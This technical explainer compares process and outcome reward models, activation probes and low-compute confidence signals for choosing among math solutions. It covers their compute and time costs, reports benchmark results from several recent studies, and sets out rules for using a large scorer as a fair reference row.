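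Majority voting over ninety solutions would not necessarily be more accurate than scoring eight solutions with a large PRM. Voting improves slowly after the first dozen or so solutions, and Singhi and colleagues found that it stopped improving at around 128 on MATH problems. A large scorer adds relatively less compute when the generator is also large, but it also improved accuracy less in that case. With a 72-billion-parameter generator, the large PRM beat majority voting by only half a point.

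### Elapsed time

A scorer adds less delay than its operation count suggests, because it reads all the tokens of a finished solution in parallel. A generator writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU must read the model's weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3 trillion bytes per second, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs at least 4.7 seconds to write 1,000 tokens. Writing eight solutions in parallel takes about as long as writing one, because all eight use the same read of the weights.

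The large scorer's 1,152 trillion operations would take about 0.6 seconds on two H100s, each of which can perform roughly 1,000 trillion per second. Real speeds are lower for both models, but this estimate suggests that scoring adds about an eighth to the elapsed time, even though it needs ten times as many operations as generation.

The same effect appears with a smaller scorer. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured generation and scoring times for AIME 2025 problems on a single H100. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 1,434 seconds on average to write 32 solutions to a problem, and a 1.5-billion-parameter ORM scored them in 1.66 seconds. Scoring needed 2.0% as many operations as generation but only 0.1% as much time. The ORM read only the final responses, without the thinking traces.

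The time saved depends on how busy the hardware is. In the same measurements, writing four solutions took barely longer than writing one (288 seconds against 273), but going from 32 to 64 nearly doubled the time. A server with many users resembles the second case, because its GPUs have little spare capacity and a large scorer's work displaces other requests. The operator of such a server can judge cost better from the number of operations and extra GPUs than from the delay one user notices.

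### When a large scorer can pay

A large scorer is easier to justify when a mistake is expensive. If a wrong answer costs $1,000, reducing the error rate by 1.7 points saves $17 per question on average, far more than a few seconds of GPU time costs. If a wrong answer costs ten cents, the saving is less than a fifth of a cent. This calculation assumes that the gain measured on benchmarks carries over to the user's own questions, and that the user can rent the GPUs briefly or keep them busy with other work.

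Another good use is filtering training data. The model card of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen ORM, reproduced in the language-model library PaddleNLP, lists rejection sampling, reinforcement learning and Best-of-N as typical uses. In rejection sampling, developers train another model on only the high-scoring solutions.

Developers pay for this filtering once, and no user waits for an answer while it runs. Scoring a million solutions of 1,000 tokens each with a 72-billion-parameter model takes 1.44 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 100 GPU-hours on GPUs that sustain 400 trillion operations per second. Users of the trained model then benefit from the filtering without running the scorer.

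### Measured scoring times

Software can affect a scorer's speed as much as size does. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) timed several scorers on 500 solutions to MATH problems, scoring one solution at a time and excluding generation time. ReProbe is a probe with fewer than 10 million parameters, described in the next section.

| Scorer | Time for 500 solutions | Time per solution |
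|---|---|---|
| ReProbe (two versions) | 13 to 14 s | 0.03 s |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 17 s | 0.03 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 34 s | 0.07 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 37 s | 0.07 s |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 4 min 22 s | 0.52 s |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 5 min 19 s | 0.64 s |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 5 min 33 s | 0.67 s |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 5 min 51 s | 0.70 s |
| H4-Qwen2.5-PRM-1.5B | 8 min 20 s | 1.00 s |

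The slowest PRM in the table took 29 times as long as the fastest, though both have the same number of parameters and the same base model. Ni and colleagues attribute such differences to engineering, since they ran each PRM with its developers' published code. They report that ReProbe is 2.6 to 25 times as fast as leading PRMs. The lower figure, from the comparison with the efficient Qwen PRM, is the better guide to how much time a small probe saves.

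Even the Qwen timings consist mostly of overhead. Solutions to MATH problems in the study averaged about 200 tokens, which a 7-billion-parameter model could process in about 3 milliseconds at an H100's full speed, but the measured time was 68 milliseconds. Scoring many solutions together would remove much of the overhead, so these timings are a poor guide to the cost on a well-run server.

Long reasoning traces should widen the gap in computation between probes and PRMs. Attention in a PRM compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the trace's length. ReProbe compares tokens only within a step. For a trace of 10,000 tokens in 100 equal steps, this means 100 times fewer comparisons. Ni and colleagues derive this advantage from theory, but their timings used short solutions.

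### Scoring during a search

Best-of-N needs one scoring pass per solution, but a search needs scores at every step. Ni and colleagues' beam search kept five partial solutions and tried five continuations of each, so the scorer had to evaluate 25 candidates per step, or about 250 for a ten-step solution.

A scorer needs less computation if it stores its results from earlier steps. If each step has 100 tokens and the scorer reprocesses the whole partial solution every time, it processes 100 tokens per candidate at the first step and 1,000 at the last. The total over the search is 137,500 tokens, compared with 25,000 if it processes only the new steps. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, a 72-billion-parameter scorer would use about 57 times as much computation as the generator if it reprocesses everything, and 10 times as much if it processes only the new steps. Storing the earlier results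 takes memory beyond the 144 GB needed for the weights.

A search also loses some of the benefit of parallel reading, because the generator must wait at each step for the scores that determine which candidates to keep.

### Scorers that write critiques

Generative PRMs lose the speed of parallel reading because they write their critiques one token at a time. Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter GenPRM needed eight critiques of every step to beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on ProcessBench.

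The smaller model uses less memory but not necessarily less computation. The large PRM uses 144 trillion operations to read a 1,000-token solution, and a 7-billion-parameter model can write about 10,000 tokens with the same number. Checking a ten-step solution eight times requires 80 critiques, so GenPRM uses more computation than the large PRM once the critiques average more than about 130 tokens. If they average 300 tokens, it uses more than twice as much. The checks would then also take at least 14 seconds on the H100 from the earlier example, even if all eight ran in parallel, while writing the solution takes under 5 seconds.

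Zhao and colleagues acknowledge GenPRM's extra computation as a limitation, but a generator can also use the critiques to revise its solution. Over four mathematics benchmarks and two generators, three rounds of revision with GenPRM's critiques raised average accuracy from 45.7% to 51.5%, compared with 47.2% using critiques from a general reasoning model of the same size. Part of the extra computation therefore produces feedback that an ordinary PRM does not provide, since a single score doesn't show the generator what to change.

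### Verification or more solutions?

Earlier studies often compared generative verifiers with majority voting at the same number of solutions, which ignores the cost of the checks. Singhi and colleagues compared them at equal computation. They studied verifiers that write a critique of the whole solution and then give a verdict. If a method writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is:

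C = S(1 + λV)

The fine-tuned verifiers generated up to twice as many tokens as the solutions, so λ was 2. Generating a solution and checking it 32 times therefore takes 65 units of computation. On MATH, this verifier matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions but needed eight times as much computation. The table gives the results for other models and problems, and the baseline in each row is the computation that majority voting needed.

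| Generator and problems | Computation to match majority voting's best result | Largest reported gain | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Nearly double | 256 times |

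The MATH tests used only 128 problems, so a gain of 1.7% is about two problems. The need for extra computation is more certain than the exact gains, since every model needed at least four times as much computation just to catch up.

Verification is more useful on hard problems and when additional votes stop helping. On the hardest level of MATH, it solved up to 30% more problems than majority voting, in relative terms. Singhi and colleagues found that, for a compute budget C, the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. A tenfold increase in budget is therefore best spent on generating about 3.7 times as many solutions and checking each one about 2.5 times as often.

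Montgomery and colleagues also compared scorers that read each solution in one pass. On AIME 2025, using their 1.5-billion-parameter ORM alone to choose the highest-scoring of 32 solutions gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for majority voting. Weighted voting reached 68.8%.

A second hybrid rule, pessimistic verification, did slightly better, with 69.1%. It takes the average score of an answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with few votes:

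penalty = 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

Here N is the number of solutions and n is the number that gave this answer. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.08 for one that appears 20 times. Subtracting the penalty would lower a single solution's score from 0.90 to 0.03, but a common answer's average score only from 0.50 to 0.42. The rule protects against a rare mistake that the scorer rates highly.

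The study's generative verifier, Heimdall, has 32 billion parameters. Checking 32 solutions once with Heimdall took over 50% more computation than writing them, and about 76 times as much as scoring them with the small ORM. Checking them twice took 57 minutes, while writing them took 24. The hybrid rules were more accurate for any budget below 22.5 minutes, but with more time, checking each solution twice was more accurate.

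Montgomery and colleagues report that the hybrid approach was up to 15.3 points more accurate than generative verification at the same budget. That gap occurred at a budget of 13.8 minutes, when, by their timings, the generative method could write and check only one solution, leaving no alternatives to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, enough for four solutions, the gap was 2.8 points. The smaller gap is a fairer measure of the advantage, although the larger one does show that generative checks are a poor use of a very small budget.

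Better voting weights can also reduce the number of extra solutions needed. Neither equal-computation study tested a 72-billion-parameter PRM that scores in one pass. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, scoring each solution this way would take about as many operations as five written checks at λ = 2, but it would finish much sooner.

### Reusing the generator's work

A scorer can be much smaller if it doesn't have to interpret the solution from scratch. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrajSelector*, built one with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the internal activations of the generator, Qwen3-8B. It works as follows:

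1. While the generator writes, the program saves its final-layer activations at the last token of each step.
2. The small model reads this sequence, one item per step, and estimates whether each step is right, wrong or neutral.
3. The score of the solution is the average probability of "right" over all its steps.

The training labels indicate only whether the final answer was correct. The neutral category reduces the harm from steps whose quality doesn't match the outcome, such as good steps in a failed solution. If the answer was right, the training loss is low when the combined probability of "right" and "neutral" is high, so the model can mark a doubtful step as neutral without penalty.

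TrajSelector reads one item per step instead of every token, which saves far more computation than its smaller size alone would. For a 1,000-token solution with ten steps, it needs about 12 billion operations, compared with 14 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter PRM.

It was tested on 260 competition problems from six collections, with 32 solutions per problem. The table shows the sum of the published counts of correct answers.

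| Method | Correct answers out of 260 |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 104 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 105 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 112 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 115 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 119 |
| Majority voting | 124 |
| EurusPRM | 127 |
| TrajSelector | 137 |
| Pass@32 | 168 |

TrajSelector solved 13 more problems than majority voting, which is about 30% of the gap between majority voting and pass@32. It also led by 8 to 16 problems with 5, 10 and 16 solutions, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one set of samples.

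The comparison with the 7-billion-parameter PRMs is less even because Yu and colleagues trained TrajSelector on 133,000 of Qwen3-8B's solutions, while most of the PRMs had learned from other generators and shorter solutions. Part of TrajSelector's lead may therefore come from its training on this generator's solutions. It also needs access to the generator's activations, which commercial services don't normally provide, and must be retrained for each new generator.

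### General models on a fixed budget

A user without access to activations can ask a general model to choose between answers, with no extra training. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model compare two attempts at a task and rate each on a 20-point scale. Each attempt's score is the average of all the ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives them, rather than the single most likely rating. If a model gives a 60% probability to a rating of 15 and 40% to 16, the score is 15.4. These finer scores avoid ties, which affected 27% of comparisons with ordinary ratings.

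On Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, the verifier ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 73.1% of the time with a one-level scale and 77.5% of the time with a 20-level scale. The finer scale required no additional calls to the model. Repeating each comparison 16 times raised the rate from 74.7% to 77.5%, at 16 times the cost. Someone with a limited budget should therefore use the finer scale first and add repetition only if they can afford it.

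Comparing every pair of candidates also takes a lot of compute when there are many of them. Kwok and colleagues first compare each candidate with two others, select the k best as pivots, and then compare the remaining candidates only with the pivots. For N candidates, this takes N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. With 20 candidates and three pivots, that is 74 comparisons, instead of 190 for every pair.

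The method saves little when there are few candidates. Five candidates form only ten pairs, but the formula gives 12 comparisons with two pivots. The main Terminal-Bench test used five candidates, eight repetitions and three criteria. If each criterion needs its own call, choosing one answer from ten comparisons takes 240 calls. Accuracy rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, and perfect selection would have reached 92.1%.

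This approach needs no dedicated scoring hardware, but its total cost can still be high. The evidence for mathematics is also indirect, because Kwok and colleagues tested selection on coding, robotics and medical tasks and used mathematics problems only to train a generator. Using the verifier's scores in that training reduced the number of steps by about 10%.

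## What does it mean to use a large scorer as an upper bound for confidence?

A scorer that needs too much compute to run on every answer can still be useful in an experiment. Researchers developing a low-compute confidence signal, such as token probability or agreement between samples, can run a strong PRM on the same solutions and include its result in their table as a reference row. The gap between the two rows suggests how much the low-compute signal could improve.

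Suppose a confidence signal that takes little compute has an AUROC of 0.75 and the PRM has an AUROC of 0.85. The signal is 0.25 above the chance level of 0.5 and the PRM is 0.35 above it, so the signal achieves 71% of the PRM's improvement over chance. Against a scorer with an AUROC of 0.95, the same signal would achieve only 56%. The label "upper bound" makes it easy to forget that this percentage depends on the PRM as much as on the signal.

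Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is an obvious candidate for the reference row, but few, if any, confidence studies seem to use it this way. Studies that include PRMs mostly use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and several leave PRMs out.

### Three kinds of upper bound

Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N solutions is right, is a true limit on selection. Ni and colleagues, who developed the ReProbe probe, label it "Upper Bound" in their Best-of-N results. On their three mathematics sets, a single Qwen3-8B solution was right for 87.4% of problems on average, and at least one of ten was right for 98.8%.

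The limit applies only to a fixed pool of solutions, because a method that writes new ones can return an answer that the pool lacked. Pass@N also doesn't limit AUROC. A perfect ranking, with an AUROC of 1, is possible in principle for any pool that contains both right and wrong solutions, however hard the problems are.

A rule fitted with the true labels, such as the "Optimal" weights from Kuang and colleagues, is a weaker kind of bound. Because it uses the correct answers, methods without them may not be able to match its accuracy. Other scorers could still exceed it, because it depends on the scores of one particular PRM.

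The accuracy of a strong PRM is only an empirical reference, a lower bound on what the best possible scorer could achieve. Other signals can beat it, partly because they can use information other than the text, which is a PRM's only input. A probe, for example, uses the generator's activations.

### PRM rows that a cheap signal beat

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, compared PRMs with a score that needs no training. A language model reads a solution, and the score is the average probability the model gives to the tokens of the final answer. If the answer is 30, and the model gives 0.8 to the 3 and 0.6 to the 0, the score is 0.7.

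The test, RewardMATH, has one correct and nine incorrect solutions for each problem, so random choice succeeds 10% of the time. Answer confidence from a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the correct solution for 27.1% of the problems. The best PRM in the table, ReasonEval-7B, scored 20.3%, and its 34-billion-parameter version scored 18.4%. The best trained reward model of any kind was an ORM, at 37.3%. Answer confidence from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher, at 40.2%.

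The comparison included only older PRMs, not the Qwen PRMs of January 2025. The result shows that a PRM baseline can be easy to beat, but not that answer confidence beats the best PRMs. Other models had written the solutions, so the 7-billion-parameter model was judging their work, which takes about as much computation as running a PRM of the same size. Answer confidence takes almost no extra computation only when the generator scores its own solutions, since it has already calculated the probabilities.

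### How ReProbe works

ReProbe provides a better test, because Ni and colleagues compared it with eight PRMs that included two strong ones from Qwen. The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters and scores each step as follows:

1. While the generator writes, the program saves information about each token. One version of the probe uses the activations from all layers. Another uses the attention weights over the five preceding tokens and the output scores of the likeliest next tokens.
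2. A linear layer compresses this information, and a single transformer layer relates the tokens of the step to one another.
3. The probe averages the results over all the tokens in the step.
4. A small two-layer network turns the average into a probability that the step is correct.

For the training data, Qwen3-8B wrote three solutions to each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K, about 32,000 in all. DeepSeek-R1 in one version, and Qwen3-8B itself in the other, then labelled every step with access to the known answer. Ni and colleagues call the second version self-supervised, but it still needs problems with known answers. Training took about 4 GPU-hours with activations and 32 with attention weights, and did not change the generator.

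The useful information is often at the end of a step. When the researchers replaced the activations of one token at a time with an average, the last token had the largest effect in about 40% of steps, and a full stop had the largest effect in about 27%. The generator's internal estimate of its own reliability may change most when it completes a step.

### ReProbe against the PRMs

The test measured how well each scorer detected wrong steps in Qwen3-8B's solutions. It covered three mathematics sets (MATH, GSM8K and the university-level proofs of ProofNet), three kinds of planning problem, and two sets of science and general-knowledge questions. The table gives the average PR-AUC, counting wrong steps as positives.

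| Scorer | Mathematics | Planning and questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Best untrained signal | 0.182 | 0.418 |
| Best PRM with 1.5 billion parameters | 0.281 | 0.433 |
| Best PRM with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| Best version of ReProbe | 0.498 | 0.667 |

The chance levels differ because wrong steps were much more common in the planning problems. On mathematics, the best untrained signal achieved only 14% of the large PRM's gain over chance, while the probe achieved 96%. That untrained signal, semantic entropy, also took a lot of compute, because it compares the meanings of alternative versions of each step, and the researchers sampled ten versions every time.

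On planning and general questions, the probe's gain over chance was about a third larger than the PRM's. Someone who treated the PRM as an upper bound would have concluded that no signal could score above 0.595 there. The probe was trained only on mathematics problems, so familiarity with the other subjects cannot explain its lead. However, unlike the PRMs, it was trained on solutions from this generator.

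The result varies with the generator. The table compares the best PRM with the best probe for all four generators in the study.

| Generator | PRM, mathematics | Probe, mathematics | PRM, other subjects | Probe, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.514 | 0.498 | 0.595 | 0.667 |
| Phi-4 | 0.373 | 0.300 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.371 | 0.403 | 0.467 | 0.474 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.748 | 0.631 | 0.532 | 0.558 |

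The PRM's large lead with Qwen3-32B on mathematics comes entirely from GSM8K, where it scored 0.930 and the probe scored 0.535. The probe was slightly ahead on MATH and ProofNet. Outside mathematics, its lead was substantial only with Qwen3-8B, so the 0.667 is the most favorable case.

Better detection of wrong steps also did little to improve final answers. With Qwen3-8B, the best PRM and the best probe each chose the right answer for 89.7% of the mathematics problems, far below the pass@10 of 98.8%. On the other subjects, the probe chose the right answer for 47.1% of problems and the PRM for 45.2%, while pass@N was 56.1%.

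With Qwen3-1.7B, the order reversed. The probe was better at detecting wrong steps, but over five problem sets, picking answers by the best PRM's scores was correct 63.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for both the probe and plain token probability. On the science questions, token probability was correct 59.7% of the time and the probe 45.9%, below the 48.3% for a single solution.

### Limits of the comparison

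The evaluation includes no PRM larger than 8 billion parameters. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM finds more errors on ProcessBench than the 7-billion-parameter one, so it would probably raise the values in the reference row for mathematics. These results don't show how it would do on planning.

DeepSeek-R1 labelled the test steps as right or wrong. It agreed with human labels on 95% of the PRM800K steps that Ni and colleagues checked, but on only 87% of the ProofNet steps. Since only about 18% of Qwen3-8B's ProofNet steps count as wrong, DeepSeek-R1's mistakes could affect the scores on that set considerably. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the training data for one version of the probe, which might have favored that version. This can't explain the probe's success, because the version trained on Qwen3-8B's labels did better on average.

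The cost of the labels is also unclear. Ni and colleagues put it at about $200 per generator when they describe the training, but at more than $2,000 when they discuss the method's limitations. The difference matters because every new generator needs its own probe.

### Adding the probe to the PRM

If a PRM were a true upper bound, adding a second signal could not improve on it. Ni and colleagues tested this by fitting a logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the two scores, on 200 training questions. The table shows the PR-AUC for detecting Qwen3-8B's wrong steps.

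| Scorer | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.301 |
| The same PRM with the probe | 0.613 | 0.674 | 0.318 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.310 |
| The same PRM with the probe | 0.573 | 0.710 | 0.327 |

All six results improved, even though the probe alone scored lower than at least one of the PRMs on every set. Some of the gains are small, but together they are good evidence that neither PRM was an upper bound on the subject it was trained on. Ni and colleagues attribute the gains to combining the PRM's own knowledge with the generator's confidence, which the probe supplies. The gains could also arise because averaging any two imperfect scorers cancels some of their errors. The study doesn't test a combination of the two PRMs, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

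The researchers also built a cascade to run the PRM less often. The probe scores every step, and the PRM scores only the steps where the probe's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.3 skipped about 56% of the PRM's evaluations and matched its PR-AUC of 0.585. On ProofNet, a threshold of 0.1 skipped 31% and gave a PR-AUC of 0.303, compared with 0.301 for the PRM alone.

A poorly chosen threshold can make the cascade worse than the probe alone. On ProofNet, a threshold of 0.3 lowered the PR-AUC to 0.234, compared with 0.260 for the probe. The cascade ranks steps by a mixture of scores from two models, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from the other. The reported savings were also obtained with a different threshold for each set, and a user with new problems wouldn't know in advance which one to choose.

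Skipping 56% of the evaluations saves less than 56% of the computation. A PRM normally scores all the steps of a solution in one pass, and scoring a late step requires processing all the earlier ones. The MATH solutions had about six steps on average. If the probe sent 44% of the steps to the PRM at random, 97% of six-step solutions would still need it at least once. The cascade should save more during a search, when the PRM would otherwise run after every step.

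### Confidence signals tested without a PRM

Several recent studies report good results for signals that need little compute, but don't compare them with a PRM. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, left PRMs out because they need extensive training. Their method samples several solutions and joins them into a graph in which each step is a node. An auxiliary model identifies steps that mean the same, and the best-performing version merges these into one node, whose weight is the number of steps merged. The score of a path from the question to an answer is the product of the weights along it, and an answer's confidence is its paths' share of the total score.

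Suppose two solutions to the flamingo problem share their first step, then take different second steps and both reach 24. A third solution has two steps of its own and reaches 30. The shared node has a weight of 2, so the two paths to 24 score 2 each and the path to 30 scores 1. The confidence in 24 is 4/5, or 0.80, while simple agreement would give 2/3, or 0.67.

On MATH-500, the graph method had an AUROC of 0.815 with a Gemma model and 0.840 with a Llama model, compared with 0.753 and 0.793 for simple agreement. The reason for leaving out PRMs is not very convincing, because anyone can download a trained PRM, and a PRM of the generator's size needs about as much computation to read one solution as the generator needs to write another. The graph method needs several more solutions, plus the auxiliary model.

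Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, had a better reason. They wanted to know how well a model recognizes the limits of its own knowledge, and an external scorer can't answer that. They make small random changes to the generator's attention weights and measure how much its predictions for each token change:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens.
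- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the separate predictions.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part, and it measures how much the altered copies disagree.

Suppose two copies of the generator assign probabilities to 12 and 18 as the number of pink flamingos. If both give each number a probability of 0.5, the total and aleatoric uncertainty are both 0.69, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0. If one copy gives 12 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the total is still 0.69, but the aleatoric part falls to 0.33 and the epistemic part rises to 0.37. The uncertainty of a solution is the sum of the uncertainties of its tokens.

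On MATH-500, the best versions had an AUROC of 0.806 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.829 with an 8-billion-parameter one. DeepConf, which uses the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, had 0.718 and 0.719. But on GSM8K, DeepConf was slightly ahead with both models.

The large lead on MATH-500 had little effect on selection. Zhang, Shi and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem from the larger model, kept the least uncertain 10% and took a vote. The epistemic version reached 65.5% and DeepConf 64.3%. One likely reason is that the AUROC compares solutions to different problems. Longer solutions have more tokens to add up, so the sum may partly reflect how hard a problem is.

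The same question arises for a probe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained this linear classifier, which reads Qwen3-8B's activations just before the final answer, on about 4,000 MATH questions. They tested it on 580 solutions to AIME and AMC competition problems. Its AUROC was 0.894, against 0.752 for token probability, and its calibration error was 0.083, against 0.270 for the best alternative. AIME problems are much harder than AMC problems, so a probe could achieve part of this AUROC just by telling the two competitions apart.

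Sarfati and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to state its confidence accurately. The probe still ranked answers better than token probability (0.929 against 0.865). But the model's stated confidence, once recalibrated, had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

### Checking whether an answer comes back

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, calculated AUROC separately for each problem and then averaged the results, so that differences in difficulty between problems would not affect the comparison. Their signal needs only the generated text. They cut a solution off after three quarters of its tokens, have the generator finish it again, and check whether it reaches the same answer.

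Correct answers returned more often than wrong ones with all five generators and on all four benchmarks. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on a set of science olympiad problems, 66.0% of the correct answers returned, compared with 22.3% of the wrong ones.

This difference can correct a majority vote. Suppose a problem has only two candidate answers, and the generator gives the right one with probability p. The generator then finishes each solution again. If the answer changes, the two answers get equal weight and cancel out. If it stays the same, that answer gets more weight. With many samples, the right answer wins if p × 0.660 is greater than (1 − p) × 0.223, so p must exceed 0.25, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary majority vote. Real problems usually have more than two candidate answers, and the return rates vary from problem to problem.

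Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations of generator and benchmark, and its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across all 20. These values look low next to those for TokUR and the activation probe, but ranking attempts at the same problem is harder. For one generator (Ministral3-14B), self-certainty and DeepConf scored between 0.32 and 0.42, so the more confident attempts at a problem were more often wrong. Iwase and colleagues report that weighted voting with prefix consistency typically matched the best result of majority voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens. Their main comparisons don't include a PRM, so it is unclear whether PRM scores would have done better with the same amount of computation.

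### Confident answers and good reasoning

A confidence signal can pick correct answers whose reasoning is poor. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, measured this for nine models on six benchmarks. The score describes a model, not a single answer:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem.
2. The confidence of a solution is the average probability of its least likely tokens (the lowest 10%).
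3. The researchers rank all the model's solutions on a benchmark by confidence and keep the top 10%.
4. GPT-4o-mini, which sees the correct answer, rates a sample of these from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, usefulness and factual accuracy. The average, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, is the model's score.

Two models with similar accuracy on their confident solutions got very different scores. Phi-4-Reasoning was right in 79.3% of these solutions and scored 69.7, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was right in 77.1% and scored 88.5. Phi-4-Reasoning often repeated itself after solving the problem. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it raises the token probabilities and makes a repetitive solution look confident.

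In a separate test, Pathak and colleagues compared each model's most confident solution to a problem with a randomly chosen solution. For five of the nine models, the most confident solution had worse reasoning on average, and for Phi-4-Reasoning the difference was 13.4 points.

They also compared their score with the Math-Shepherd PRM on four mathematics sets. When the PRM scored all the solutions, its ranking of the nine models correlated with theirs at only 0.15. When it scored only the confident solutions and they used its last-step score, the correlation rose to 0.78. Both correlations are imprecise with only nine models, but the first comparison was misleading because the two scorers had rated different solutions. On the confident solutions, the PRM also did as well as GPT-4o-mini at predicting whether choosing by confidence would improve a model's reasoning.

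### Rules for a fair reference row

Every method in a table should score the same solutions. The AUROC should compare attempts at the same problem if the purpose is to choose among them. If the purpose is to decide which answers to trust across many problems, an AUROC over all the answers is appropriate, because recognizing a hard problem is then useful. A table that reports PR-AUC should also report the share of positives.

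The table should also state the rule used to combine the PRM's step scores into a solution score. In the RewardMATH comparison by Du and colleagues, replacing the product with the geometric mean raised ReasonEval-7B from 18.2% to 20.3% but lowered Math-Shepherd from 17.2% to 15.7%. A badly chosen rule lowers the PRM's result, which makes confidence look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the rule for each PRM on separate problems before the test.

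A mathematics PRM is a reasonable reference for math problems with known answers. In other subjects it is just another method, and its score gives little evidence of how much improvement is still possible. Even within mathematics, a probe trained on the generator's own solutions has an advantage over a PRM that has never seen them. Fitting a simple correction to the PRM's scores on the same training solutions would make the comparison fairer. Combining the low-compute signal with the PRM's score takes almost no extra compute, and if the combination clearly outperforms the PRM alone, the PRM is not an upper bound.

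Finally, the table should show how much computation each row requires. The estimates below are for an 8-billion-parameter generator and assume that computation is proportional to parameters times tokens. One unit is the computation needed to write one solution.

| Signal | Extra computation per solution |
|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost none |
| ReProbe | About 0.001 |
| Prefix consistency with one new ending | About 0.25 |
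| PRM with 7 billion parameters | 0.9 |
| TokUR | About 1 for each altered copy |
| Agreement among ten solutions | 9 |
| PRM with 72 billion parameters | 9 |

A study that uses the largest PRM as its reference should also report how well agreement among ten solutions performs, since both take about the same amount of computation.
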